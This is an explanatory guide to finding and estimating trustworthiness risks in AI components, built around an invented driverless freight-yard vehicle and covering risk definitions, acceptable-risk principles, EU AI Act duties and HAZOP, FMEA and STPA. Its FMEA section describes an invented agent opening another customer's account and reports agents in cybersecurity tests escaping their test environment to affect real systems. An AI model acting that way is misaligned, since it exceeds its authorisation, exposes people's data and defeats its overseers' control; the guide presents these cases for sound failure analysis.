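# Identifying and estimating trustworthiness risks in AI components during development

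## What a trustworthiness risk in an AI component is

An AI component is a part of a larger system that consists of a trained model, the data pipeline that feeds it, and any processing of its output. Examples include the lane detector in a car, the software in a hospital scanner that marks suspected tumours, and the text generator behind a company's customer service chat. A component has a trustworthiness risk when it could cause harm because it lacks a property that people rely on, such as reliability, security or fairness. Before release, developers have to find these risks, estimate their size, and change the design where a risk is too large to accept.

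In an invented example, a driverless vehicle moves trailers around a freight yard where people also walk. A camera faces forward, a neural network marks any person in each image, and a control program brakes when a mark lies in the vehicle's path. The AI component consists of the network, the code that prepares the images, and the code that turns marks into positions on the ground. The brakes, the control program, any other sensors, the fences, and the rules for people on foot belong to the surrounding system.

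### The component and the system around it

The standard definition of an AI component, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is only "functional element that constructs an AI system". This is too vague to work with because it doesn't tell a tester where the element ends. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful boundary, in which the component begins where production data enters the pipeline and ends where other software picks up the output. It treats run-time monitoring as a separate part of the system.

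The line between component and product matters because one team often builds the component and another team, or another company, builds the product. The component team can test only the properties on its side of the line. To identify those properties, Lewis and colleagues copied 163 quality attributes word for word onto cards from three ISO standards and two published studies, one from Booking.com and one from academia. Four people, two with a software background and two from data science, sorted the cards by meaning into 80 groups, then labelled each group by where someone could test it.

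They judged 44 groups testable on the component, 65 to be properties of the system that place requirements on the component, and 10 testable only on the whole system. A group could carry more than one label, and 40 of the 44 testable groups were also system properties that place requirements on the component. Only four concern the component alone. So for nearly everything a component team can measure, the acceptable value has to come from the system. An engineer can time the yard vehicle's detector on a bench, for example, but how many milliseconds are acceptable depends on the vehicle's speed and braking distance. Properties that can't be tested on the component alone can also constrain it. For example, the need to coexist with other software on shared hardware limits how much memory and computing time the component may use.

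These labels are judgements, and another team might well label some groups differently. Before discussion, the four annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.54 (1 is full agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). They resolved their disagreements through discussion. From the 44 testable groups they defined 35 attributes, which they cut in further rounds to 30 in seven categories: behaviour analysis, confidence, consistency, continued operation, maintenance and evolution, responsible AI, and security and privacy. Along the way the team dropped "trustworthiness" itself, which they concluded was a composite of several other attributes. In a later survey, 22 practitioners agreed that testing such attributes catches problems earlier.

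### The trustworthiness characteristics

Other sources also treat trustworthiness as a composite. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and lists fifteen example characteristics, from accountability to usability. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, add that nobody can strictly measure trustworthiness, since measurement needs a physical property and a reference quantity of the same kind. People can instead place each characteristic on its own scale.

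A trustworthiness characteristic is a property that helps determine whether relying on an AI component is justified. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups these characteristics under seven headings in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework. The examples on the right are invented.

| Characteristic | What it covers | How its absence could do harm |
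|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Doing what the intended use requires, without failure, under stated conditions | The yard detector misses a person in heavy rain |
| Safe | Staying out of states that endanger life, health, property or the environment | The vehicle keeps moving while the detector restarts |
| Secure and resilient | Withstanding attacks and unexpected events, and degrading gracefully | A printed pattern on a jacket suppresses detection |
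| Accountable and transparent | Giving people information about the system and someone who answers for it | After a collision, nobody can establish which model version was running |
| Explainable and interpretable | Showing how an output came about and what it means | A doctor follows a wrong tumour score, having no way to question it |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protecting people's control over information about themselves | A chat assistant gives one customer's address to another |
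| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Avoiding harmful bias and discrimination | The detector misses wheelchair users more often than people who walk |

The headings affect one another. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, and warns that improving one characteristic can worsen another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy when data are sparse. The list may also change, because NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

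NIST calls all seven characteristics attributes of a socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people and organisations around it. This is in tension with the quality model, in which Lewis and colleagues list fairness, privacy and even consideration of health and safety risks among the properties that one can test on a component. Both positions can hold if one is careful about what the test measures. A tester can measure how often the detector misses wheelchair users, but whether the yard is safe for them also depends on everything else in it. The quality model's wording on health and safety is also too narrow for this case, because it refers to "system users", and a worker on foot is not a user of the vehicle.

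Mattioli and colleagues point out that one can approach almost any characteristic as a matter of quality, by raising the chance of meeting expectations, or as a matter of risk, by lowering the chance of failing to meet them. Approaching it as risk means asking, for each row of the table, what harm could follow and how likely it is.

### Two definitions of risk

Managers and safety engineers use the word "risk" differently, and a team that mixes the two uses will end up with a muddled list of risks. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are typically those of an organisation, and the effect can be good or bad. Safety standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary,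 takes this wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards.

Suppose the yard vehicle brakes for shadows and delays trailers all day. Under ISO 31000, this is a risk to the operator's throughput. A late launch is also a risk, as is the chance that the vehicle moves more trailers than planned. Under the safety definition, none of these counts unless the needless braking could hurt somebody. Failing to detect a person is a risk under both definitions, though an organisation that considers only its own objectives could record it as a legal cost.

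The definitions differ less than they seem to. ERA's *Risk* (2018), a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, notes that people who speak of the "effect of uncertainty" often still express it as consequences and likelihood. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) combines the two approaches by using probability and magnitude but allowing consequences to be positive or negative. The remaining difference is whose loss counts. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, say their draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), written to support the EU's AI Act, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

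The AI Act uses the safety definition. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) lists the definition of risk as one of the points where ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, differs from the Act. A company that follows this guidance could therefore keep a thorough risk register and still leave out what the law requires. The Act also counts damage to fundamental rights as harm, so its definition of risk covers discrimination and privacy breaches as well as injury.

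The safety definition is more useful for work on a component because it has two parts that a team can try to estimate separately. The residual risk is the risk that remains after the team has put its safeguards in place, and the people in the yard bear it.

### From a fault to an injury

One evening a worker in the yard crouches beside a trailer to check a coupling. The detector's training images contained hardly any crouching people, and that gap is the fault. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), following the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, defines a fault as the established or supposed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to its failure. The network processes the image and marks nobody. The component has failed because it has not done what the system requires of it. "Misses a crouching person in low light" is a failure mode,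 a particular way the component can fail.

Because there is no mark in the vehicle's path, the control program does not brake, and the vehicle rolls towards the worker. This is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The European Commission uses the broader definition from product law, "potential source of harm", which would include the heavy vehicle itself. Defining the hazard as a state lets an engineer ask how often the system enters that state and how it gets out again. If the vehicle hits the worker, the injury is the harm.

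The detector can miss a worker without the vehicle hitting them. The worker may stand up and be detected in the next image. A second sensor may trigger the brakes, or the worker may hear the vehicle and step aside. The detector's test results don't account for any of these possibilities, so its error rate alone does not determine the risk.

Suppose an early version of the detector misses one person in 1,000. A shop installs the same network above its entrance to count visitors. On a day with 5,000 visitors, the count is about five short, which harms nobody. In the yard, each miss leaves a person in front of a moving vehicle with one fewer safeguard. "99.9% accurate" would be a fair description of the network in both places. The kind of error also matters. A false alarm delays the yard vehicle by a few seconds, but in a car on a motorway it could mean hard braking in front of a lorry.

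### Why learned components need their own methods

Safety engineers had methods for analysing software long before neural networks. Delseny and colleagues, a working group from French aerospace, rail and car companies and research institutes, give two reasons why those methods do not carry over directly. First, a learned component's behaviour is determined by data rather than by instructions, as in conventional software. Second, learning involves chance, which conventional algorithms essentially do not. A finished network may well return the same answer every time for the same image, but that answer depends partly on chance in the selection of training examples and in the training process.

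One consequence is that a reviewer has no complete specification to check the network against. A reviewer can check a brake controller line by line against written requirements, but nobody can write a requirement that settles, for every possible image, whether it shows a person. Engineers instead write "detect every person in the vehicle's path" and rely on training examples to define the rest.

Even if developers knew exactly what the right answer was, training would fall short of it. Delseny and colleagues divide this shortfall into three errors. Approximation error is the distance between the ideal function and the closest one that the chosen type of model can express. Estimation error is the distance from that closest function to the best one obtainable from the training data, which are only a sample. Optimization error arises when the training algorithm stops short of that best function.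 The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. The crouching worker is mainly a case of estimation error, so more images of crouching people should help. If the network is too small to pick out distant figures, more images will do little.

A component's failure rate also depends on its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. Suppose the early detector misses 0.05% of people by day and 0.55% after dark. In a yard where 90% of encounters happen by day, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.55% = 0.1%, the same one in 1,000 as before. If the vehicle moves to a yard where half the encounters happen after dark, the rate triples to 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 0.55% = 0.3%, even though the component is unchanged. Conventional software also fails on some inputs and not others, but an engineer who finds the defect in it can usually repair it without affecting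 the rest.

Fixing one fault in a learned component without causing others is hard, because the usual repair is retraining, which can change behaviour anywhere. For example, retraining a detector on additional night images may fix its misses after dark but cause new ones in fog. The overall error rate can stay the same while the detector misses different people. Lewis and colleagues include reproducibility in their model partly for this reason. Reproducibility is the capability of a training process to yield functionally equivalent models from similar data. Teams have to test for it, and until they do, their test results apply only to the version tested.

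### When the component is a bought-in language model

Many teams now build a component without training a model. They buy access to a language model and add instructions, retrieved documents and an output filter. The component must still meet the product's requirements, as Lewis and colleagues stress for pre-trained models generally. About 70% of the properties that their survey respondents named apply to both language models and older kinds of model. Respondents tied a few mainly to language models, including confabulation (fluent invention of falsehoods), controllability and the cleaning of outputs before other software uses them.

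The larger change is that the team can know less about the component. It usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot rule out that the data included its test questions and that a good score reflects memorization. It can seldom trace a failure to a fault. If a customer service assistant invents a refund rule and a customer loses money by relying on it, the team can observe the failure and the harm but can only guess at the cause. If the supplier replaces the model behind the same interface, the team faces all the problems of retraining without having chosen to retrain.

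The supplier's own risk figures only partly fill this gap. NIST warns that a supplier may measure risk differently from the buyer and may not disclose its method, and that a buyer may overlook risks in its own use that the original developer never considered. A low rate of false statements on general questions is weak evidence that the component will describe one company's refund policy correctly. The buyer has to test the assembled component on the questions its own customers ask.

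### The order of the work

The team first states the system's intended use and how much risk is acceptable, then searches for ways the component could contribute to harm. It uses the acceptable level of risk to set a limit on the component's errors and estimates how the component performs against that limit, including under unfamiliar conditions, under attack, and for different groups of people. It then compares the risks, changes the design where necessary, and has someone check the reasoning before release. After a design change, the team usually returns to an earlier step.

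## Stating the intended use and the acceptable risk

The team first writes down what the component is for, where it will run, whom it could harm and how much risk is acceptable. These statements determine what counts as a failure and which inputs belong in a test. The team should write them before it has any test results, because a team that already knows the component's error rate will find it easy to call that rate acceptable.

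### The intended use

A usable statement names the component's output, the decision that depends on it, and the uses the team has ruled out. For the yard vehicle, it might read: "The component marks every person in the vehicle's path early enough for the vehicle to stop. Nobody uses its output to identify workers or time their breaks." The exclusion matters because the same camera could track how fast people work. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses, and the team has not assessed the harms such a use could cause.

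Engineers do not fully control the statement of intended use. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard takes its definition of "intended purpose" from the AI Act, and the definition covers sales and promotional material as well as the instructions for use. If the provider advertises all-weather operation in a brochure, the team can't assume that excluding fog in the manual removes it from the intended purpose.

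The team also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It can be intentional or unintentional. For example, a yard supervisor who is behind schedule may keep the vehicle running in fog. Workers who learn that the vehicle always brakes for them may also start stepping out in front of it to save a few seconds, which gives the detector more chances to miss somebody.

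The list of people who may be affected should include those who never chose to use the system. In the yard, these are workers on foot, visiting lorry drivers, and perhaps a child who has come along with a driver. A customer service assistant can harm both the customer who asks a question and another customer whose address it reveals.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the developer intends people to use the system. Car engineers call this the "operational design domain", and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) divides it into scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other road users. Similar headings work for a freight yard. All the values below are invented.

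| Element | Too vague to test | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Freight yards | The paved area inside the fence of one named yard, with slopes up to 3% |
| Light | Day and night | Daylight, or lamps giving at least 20 lux at ground level |
| Weather | Normal weather | Visibility of at least 50 metres, rain up to 10 mm an hour, no snow or ice |
| Vehicle | Low speed | Up to 15 km/h, with or without a trailer |
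| People | Pedestrians | Adults and children, on foot or in wheelchairs, standing, crouching or carrying loads, in any clothing |
| Leaving the domain | Staff use their judgement | Sensors for light, rain and visibility stop the vehicle, and a supervisor stops it for snow or ice |

Someone in the yard can check each entry in the right-hand column on the day the vehicle runs. Excluding heavy rain from the domain protects people only if a person or an instrument detects the rain and stops the vehicle.

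Suppose the statement read only "outdoor use in normal conditions". Two testers could both follow it correctly, one collecting images by day and the other after dark. Their results would differ widely, because the early detector misses people eleven times as often after dark as by day. Averaging the two results doesn't help, because the correct weights depend on the operational profile, which nobody can estimate unless the conditions are listed. The vague wording also gives the developer an excuse after a collision at dusk, because they can argue that dusk was never a "normal" condition.

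A precise domain can still be a bad one, because a team can meet almost any limit by excluding every condition in which its component fails. If the yard has fog on 40 mornings a year and the domain excludes fog, the operator needs another way to move trailers on those mornings. Otherwise somebody will probably run the vehicle in fog anyway, even though it wasn't tested in fog.

### The yard vehicle in figures

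Within its operating domain, the invented yard has these figures:

- People enter the vehicle's path twice per operating hour.
- If the camera system misses a person, a separate stop triggered by a pressure-sensitive bumper should halt the vehicle. It fails once in 100 demands.
- Half of the encounters in which neither safeguard stops the vehicle end in serious injury, which here includes death.
- The acceptable rate is one serious injury per 100,000 operating hours.

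Each figure needs a definition and a source. An "encounter" is one person entering the path once, however many images the camera takes, and the "path" is the ground the vehicle would cover before it could stop. The rate of two an hour is an average over the working day, so it understates the rate during the rush at a shift change. The bumper's failure rate might come from its manufacturer's tests, but someone must then check that they covered wet paving and a loaded trailer. The share of encounters that end in serious injury depends on speed, and would be higher if the domain allowed 25 km/h.

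The team can correct its figures for encounters, bumper failures and injuries through observation, but no measurement can settle the acceptable rate, because it is a decision about other people's safety. The team will later derive the component's error limit from this rate, so a careless choice will affect every test.

The limit applies to each vehicle separately, so the expected number of injuries grows with the size of the fleet. A vehicle that runs 5,000 hours a year and only just meets the limit would seriously injure someone about once in 20 years. Twenty such vehicles, each within the limit, would together do so about once a year.

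### Principles for deciding what is acceptable

In Britain, employers must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the classic statement of this principle, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a fenced walkway in the yard costs 40,000 euros, lasts ten years and halves the injuries. At the acceptable rate, one vehicle would cause an average of 0.5 injuries in ten years, so the walkway would prevent 0.25 injuries, at a cost of 160,000 euros per injury prevented. If the authorities value preventing a serious injury at 300,000 euros, the operator has to build the walkway.

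Under ALARP, a team can't stop reducing risk just because it has met a numerical target. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does add outer limits, and treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for almost any group of workers. The main objections are that the law has no fixed ratio at which a precaution's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and that the company that would pay for the precaution usually prepares the first estimate of both. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, regardless of the cost to them.

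French railway engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), which requires a new system to be "overall at least as good" as existing ones. The team doesn't have to put a price on injuries, but it needs a comparable system with good records, and it accepts whatever risk the old system carried. An overall comparison can also hide a transfer of risk. For example, a driverless yard vehicle has no driver to fall from the cab, so total injuries could drop while more people on foot get hurt.

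Substantial equivalence is a similar idea from US medical device law, introduced by amendments in 1976. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it has the same intended use as a device already on the market and is as safe and effective. Most AI-enabled devices in the United States have reached the market this way. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, recommended replacing the process, mainly because many of the older devices used for comparison had never been reviewed for safety and effectiveness themselves. A manufacturer could also show that a learned component is equivalent on average even though it leaves patients with one type of tumour worse off.

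Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The principle is of German origin, and the European rail standard EN 50126 describes it alongside ALARP and GAMAB. The reference rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system may add at most 5% to it, on the reasoning that a person may be exposed to about twenty such systems at once:

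2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

The customary limit for serious injuries is ten times higher, at 10⁻⁴. Unlike GAMAB, MEM needs no older system for comparison, and it limits the risk to each person rather than the average risk across everybody. But the 5% is only a convention, and childhood mortality in much of western Europe has fallen to about half the reference rate, so a recalculated limit would be about half as high. MEM also takes no account of the cost of reducing risk further, even when that cost is almost zero.

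Comparison with human drivers is the most familiar standard for driverless vehicles. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding test by comparing vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers, since average accident figures include drivers who were drunk or asleep. The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for conventional vehicles. Critics ask which humans belong in the comparison, and whether the records cover the same places, speeds and weather. People exposed to new risks may also object even if total harm falls.

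Suppose the yard's operator based its limit on this last principle. Drivers in comparable yards had seriously injured three people on foot in 150,000 hours, or one per 50,000 hours, and the operator required the driverless vehicle to be twice as safe, with at most one such injury per 100,000 hours. With only three injuries, a 95% confidence interval for the drivers' true rate runs from about one per 17,000 hours to one per 240,000, so the vehicle could meet its limit and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

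MEM would give a stricter limit. At the acceptable rate, a vehicle running 5,000 hours a year causes 0.05 serious injuries a year. If 50 people work on foot in the yard and share the risk equally, each has a yearly risk of 0.05 / 50 = 10⁻³, ten times the MEM limit. Under MEM, the operator could accept at most one serious injury per million hours. Neither principle is uniquely correct, but a reviewer could fairly ask why the operator chose the one with the looser limit.

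These principles mostly concern death and injury, and they fit other harms poorly. The law forbids discrimination by both hiring tools and human recruiters, so it makes little sense to excuse a tool because recruiters discriminate as much. For a customer service assistant, the team might instead set one limit on wrong refund answers that cost customers money and a much lower one on disclosures of personal data.

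### The legal duty in the EU

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and an assessor or a market surveillance authority may disagree later.

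The provider must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. For the yard vehicle, this means recording the limit on missed people and the reasoning behind it before the test. The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which is a good reason to name children and wheelchair users in the operating domain.

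Article 9 only partly resembles ALARP in its treatment of cost. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. Yet the article covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably mitigate. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a 2023 paper on the draft law, favoured the European Parliament's amendments because limiting the duties more clearly to what is reasonable would make the burden more proportionate. The final wording still leaves open whether providers must adopt a safeguard that is feasible but very expensive.

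These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A design already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until it changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

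A driverless vehicle confined to a private yard would probably count as machinery, which the same regulation moved to a part of Annex I where Article 9 does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The detector would be a "safety component" because its purpose is to prevent injury and its failure endangers people. Whether it is also high-risk depends on whether machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. Medical devices remain in the part of Annex I where Article 9 applies directly, though the Commission may limit duties that existing product law already covers.

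A company that supplies only the component may not be the "provider" of the high-risk system. It then takes on much of the duty through its contract with the provider, so the contract should state the operating domain and the limits.

### The European standards

Companies can meet the Act's requirements in more than one way, but if a system conforms to a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far for high-risk systems.

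That standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how an organisation that provides AI systems runs its work, in any sector. Following it would help the yard vehicle's maker show that somebody was responsible for setting the acceptable rate, but not that the rate was right.

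prEN 18228, the standard meant to support Article 9, is still a draft in December 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the organisation sent the draft to its national members on 7 May, and the European enquiry ran until the end of July. DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on the draft from 11 September to 11 November. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties apply.

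That date could slip. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the quality management draft failed its own enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The standard was published in July and cited in October. If the risk management standard has similar problems, some companies will have to comply with Article 9 before they can rely on a harmonised standard for it.

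Even the finished standard is unlikely to set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate clauses on the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Providers must also take account of the state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC define as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. A team therefore can't justify a weak detector by its own criteria if better detectors are standard in the industry.

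### International standards by sector

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000 to AI in any sector. It contains no requirements and leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the organisation, so a team using it for the yard vehicle has to add its own injury limit.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI elements in production road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard and with less consensus. This one builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that cause danger without such a fault, as when a working camera feeds a network that doesn't recognise a crouching person. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI element from those of the vehicle and build an argument that the element meets them. The specification sets no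 universal error rate. A yard vehicle that never uses public roads probably falls outside its scope, but the method suits such a vehicle well.

Medical device makers have the longest experience of writing their own criteria. ISO 14971 (2019) sets no acceptable levels of risk either, but requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk, evaluate each risk against them, and then evaluate the overall residual risk against the device's medical benefits. In 2023, British and American standards bodies published guidance on applying this process to machine learning, BS/AAMI 34971, which adds hazards for manufacturers to consider, including biased data, clinicians who trust an output too much, and models that change after release. The European draft borrows from this tradition, including ISO 14971's definition of the risk management file, so medical device makers will find much of it familiar.

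## Finding what can go wrong

Once the team has written down the intended use and the acceptable risk, it searches for ways the component could contribute to harm, a process engineers call hazard analysis. People who just ask what might go wrong tend to list failures they have already seen, so safety engineers use methods that take them through the whole design piece by piece. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without such a method, nobody can be highly certain they have found every significant risk. Even a team that follows a method exactly can still miss hazards.

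In HAZOP, the team looks for deviations in what passes between the parts of a system. In FMEA, the team lists the ways each part can fail and traces how those failures could lead to harm. In STPA, the team starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it.

### HAZOP: deviations in the data flows

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team considers what would happen if each pipe had no flow, too much flow or the wrong liquid. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for AI components, where data flows take the place of pipes. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and maps the flows between them. For each flow, the team combines an attribute, such as the value or timing of the data, with a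 guide word such as "no", "wrong" or "too late" to describe a deviation. If the deviation could hurt somebody or stop the system working, the team records its causes, consequences and possible safeguards.

Some entries for the yard vehicle might look like this. All of them are invented.

| Data flow | Guide word | Deviation and possible cause | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to network | No | A loose cable stops new images, and the software keeps processing the last one | Drives on as if the path were still empty |
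| Network to position code | No | The network marks nobody, because few training images showed crouching people | Does not brake |
| Network to position code | Part of | The network marks only one of two people walking close together | Stops, then sets off when the marked person leaves |
| Position code to control program | Wrong value | After a knock to the camera, each person appears a metre to the left | Treats somebody in its path as outside it |
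| Position code to control program | Too late | The processor is busy saving images, and positions arrive half a second late | Travels 2 metres further at 15 km/h before braking |

The control program can receive the same empty list of positions when a cable is loose and when the AI component misses a person. An engineer can handle the loose cable by timestamping each image and making the vehicle stop when the timestamps no longer advance. This kind of check doesn't reveal a missed person, so the team has to improve the training data or add another sensor.

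*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes part of a HAZOP for an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. The HAZOP applies the guide words "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to the flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. The published extract covers only "wrong value". The cause is misclassification, and the consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to the equipment, a collision or a failed inspection. The proposed safeguards are acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and a rule that the vehicle keeps the maximum safe distance when uncertain. Dong and colleagues repeat the HAZOP after adding safeguards, because these can create new requirements. For example, the distance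 rule works only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong.

"Misclassification" is a very broad cause. Qi and colleagues, who studied an underwater vehicle from the same project, argue that a HAZOP of the system alone can't identify all the remedies for it, because some depend on how developers built and trained the model. So they add one level of analysis for data collection, labelling and training, and another for the layers inside the network. At the training level, the guide word "wrong" applied to labelling points to annotators' mistakes, which can be remedied by checking the labels. They also introduce new guide words, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. In the yard, "incapable" would cover a distant shape at dusk that could be a person or a post.

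A HAZOP of the yard vehicle's component would cover 24 combinations of four data flows and six guide words. At ten minutes each, a team of five would need only four hours, or 20 person-hours. The result depends heavily on which experts take part. Qi and colleagues concede that experts may choose different guide words for the same cause. At least one entry in their table is also puzzling. It gives "insufficient energy/power" as the hazard that follows a permanent loss of camera data, though a power failure seems more likely to be the cause.

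HAZOP is also based on the assumption that problems start with a deviation from what the designers intended. If their intention is wrong, the vehicle can hurt somebody even when every flow behaves as planned.

### FMEA: failures of the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from twentieth-century military and space programmes. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) sets out the usual steps. The team lists the system's functions and the ways each could fail, then looks for the causes of each failure mode and its effects, first on the part and then on the whole system. The team then scores the failure modes to decide which to deal with first, and proposes remedies.

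For the yard vehicle, the team would look for possible failures in the data, the model, the interfaces and the work of the vehicle's operators. One data failure is that the training images include too few crouching people. A model failure could be a network too small to detect distant people. An interface failure could occur after a camera upgrade if the new images are 1,920 pixels wide but the position code is still set for 1,280, which would put people in the wrong places. An operator failure could be a lens left dirty because nobody on the night shift is assigned to clean it. In each case, the team would trace the effect upward from a missing or misplaced mark to a missing brake command.

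In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) extend FMEA to language-model agents, which call software tools, keep a memory and act over many steps. They sort failures into four levels. The examples on the right use an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds.

| Level | Failures it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Wrong predictions, unsupported statements, changed data, broken tools | The agent invents a 60-day refund period |
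| Operational loop | Wrong tool, outdated memory, skipped checks, endless retries | The payment system responds slowly, and the agent pays the same refund three times |
| Agentic conduct | Breaches of authorisation, honesty, privacy or oversight | The agent opens another customer's account to see how a similar case ended |
| Network and governance | Information lost between agents, errors that spread, weak supervision | One agent's summary omits an earlier refund, and a second agent approves another |

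Separating the second and third levels is useful because they need different remedies. An agent that pays three times may have permission for every payment, but it needs a rule for when to stop. An agent that opens the wrong account needs narrower permissions, enforced by software it can't override. A serious incident may involve several levels. In an example from Pan and colleagues, agents in cybersecurity tests found a way out of the test environment, carried on past its boundary and affected real systems. The people running the tests had too little oversight of the environment.

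For each failure mode, Pan and colleagues also list signals that could reveal it. For instance, outdated or poisoned memory may show up as unsupported claims that keep coming back. An engineer listing signals for the yard vehicle will notice that a missed person produces none in normal running. The nearest substitute is a record of every time the bumper stops the vehicle when the detector had marked nobody. The summary table from Pan and colleagues has no column for effects, so a team that copies it should add one and name the people harmed.

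An FMEA is easy to divide among specialists, because each can fill in the rows for their own part, but they can then miss hazards that involve several parts. Suppose mud splashes over the camera lens and also jams the bumper. Engineers who analyse the two parts separately may each assume that the other part still works. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats two safeguards. Shefa and Topcu compared FMEA with two other methods in a literature review and concluded that it is poorly suited to failures that arise from unforeseen interactions. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which it is hard to say that any part failed: a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

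### STPA: unsafe control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to control the system rather than a chain of broken parts. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which describes the method for a medical robot, many safety problems today come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly.

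*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains the four steps. The team first lists losses, which are events that someone affected by the system would regard as harm. For the yard vehicle, one loss is an injury to a person on foot. Another might be that a worker is disciplined because a manager used the camera to time breaks. The team then names the hazards that could lead to each loss and rewrites each hazard as a constraint. For example, it is a hazard if the vehicle is moving and a person in its path is closer than its stopping distance, so the constraint is that the vehicle must never be in that state.

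In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which shows what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. The control program controls the brakes and receives feedback from the detector. The supervisor can start and stop the vehicle, and receives feedback from a screen and the view out of the window. The company controls the supervisor through rules and delivery targets. The detector therefore appears as a source of feedback for one of several controllers.

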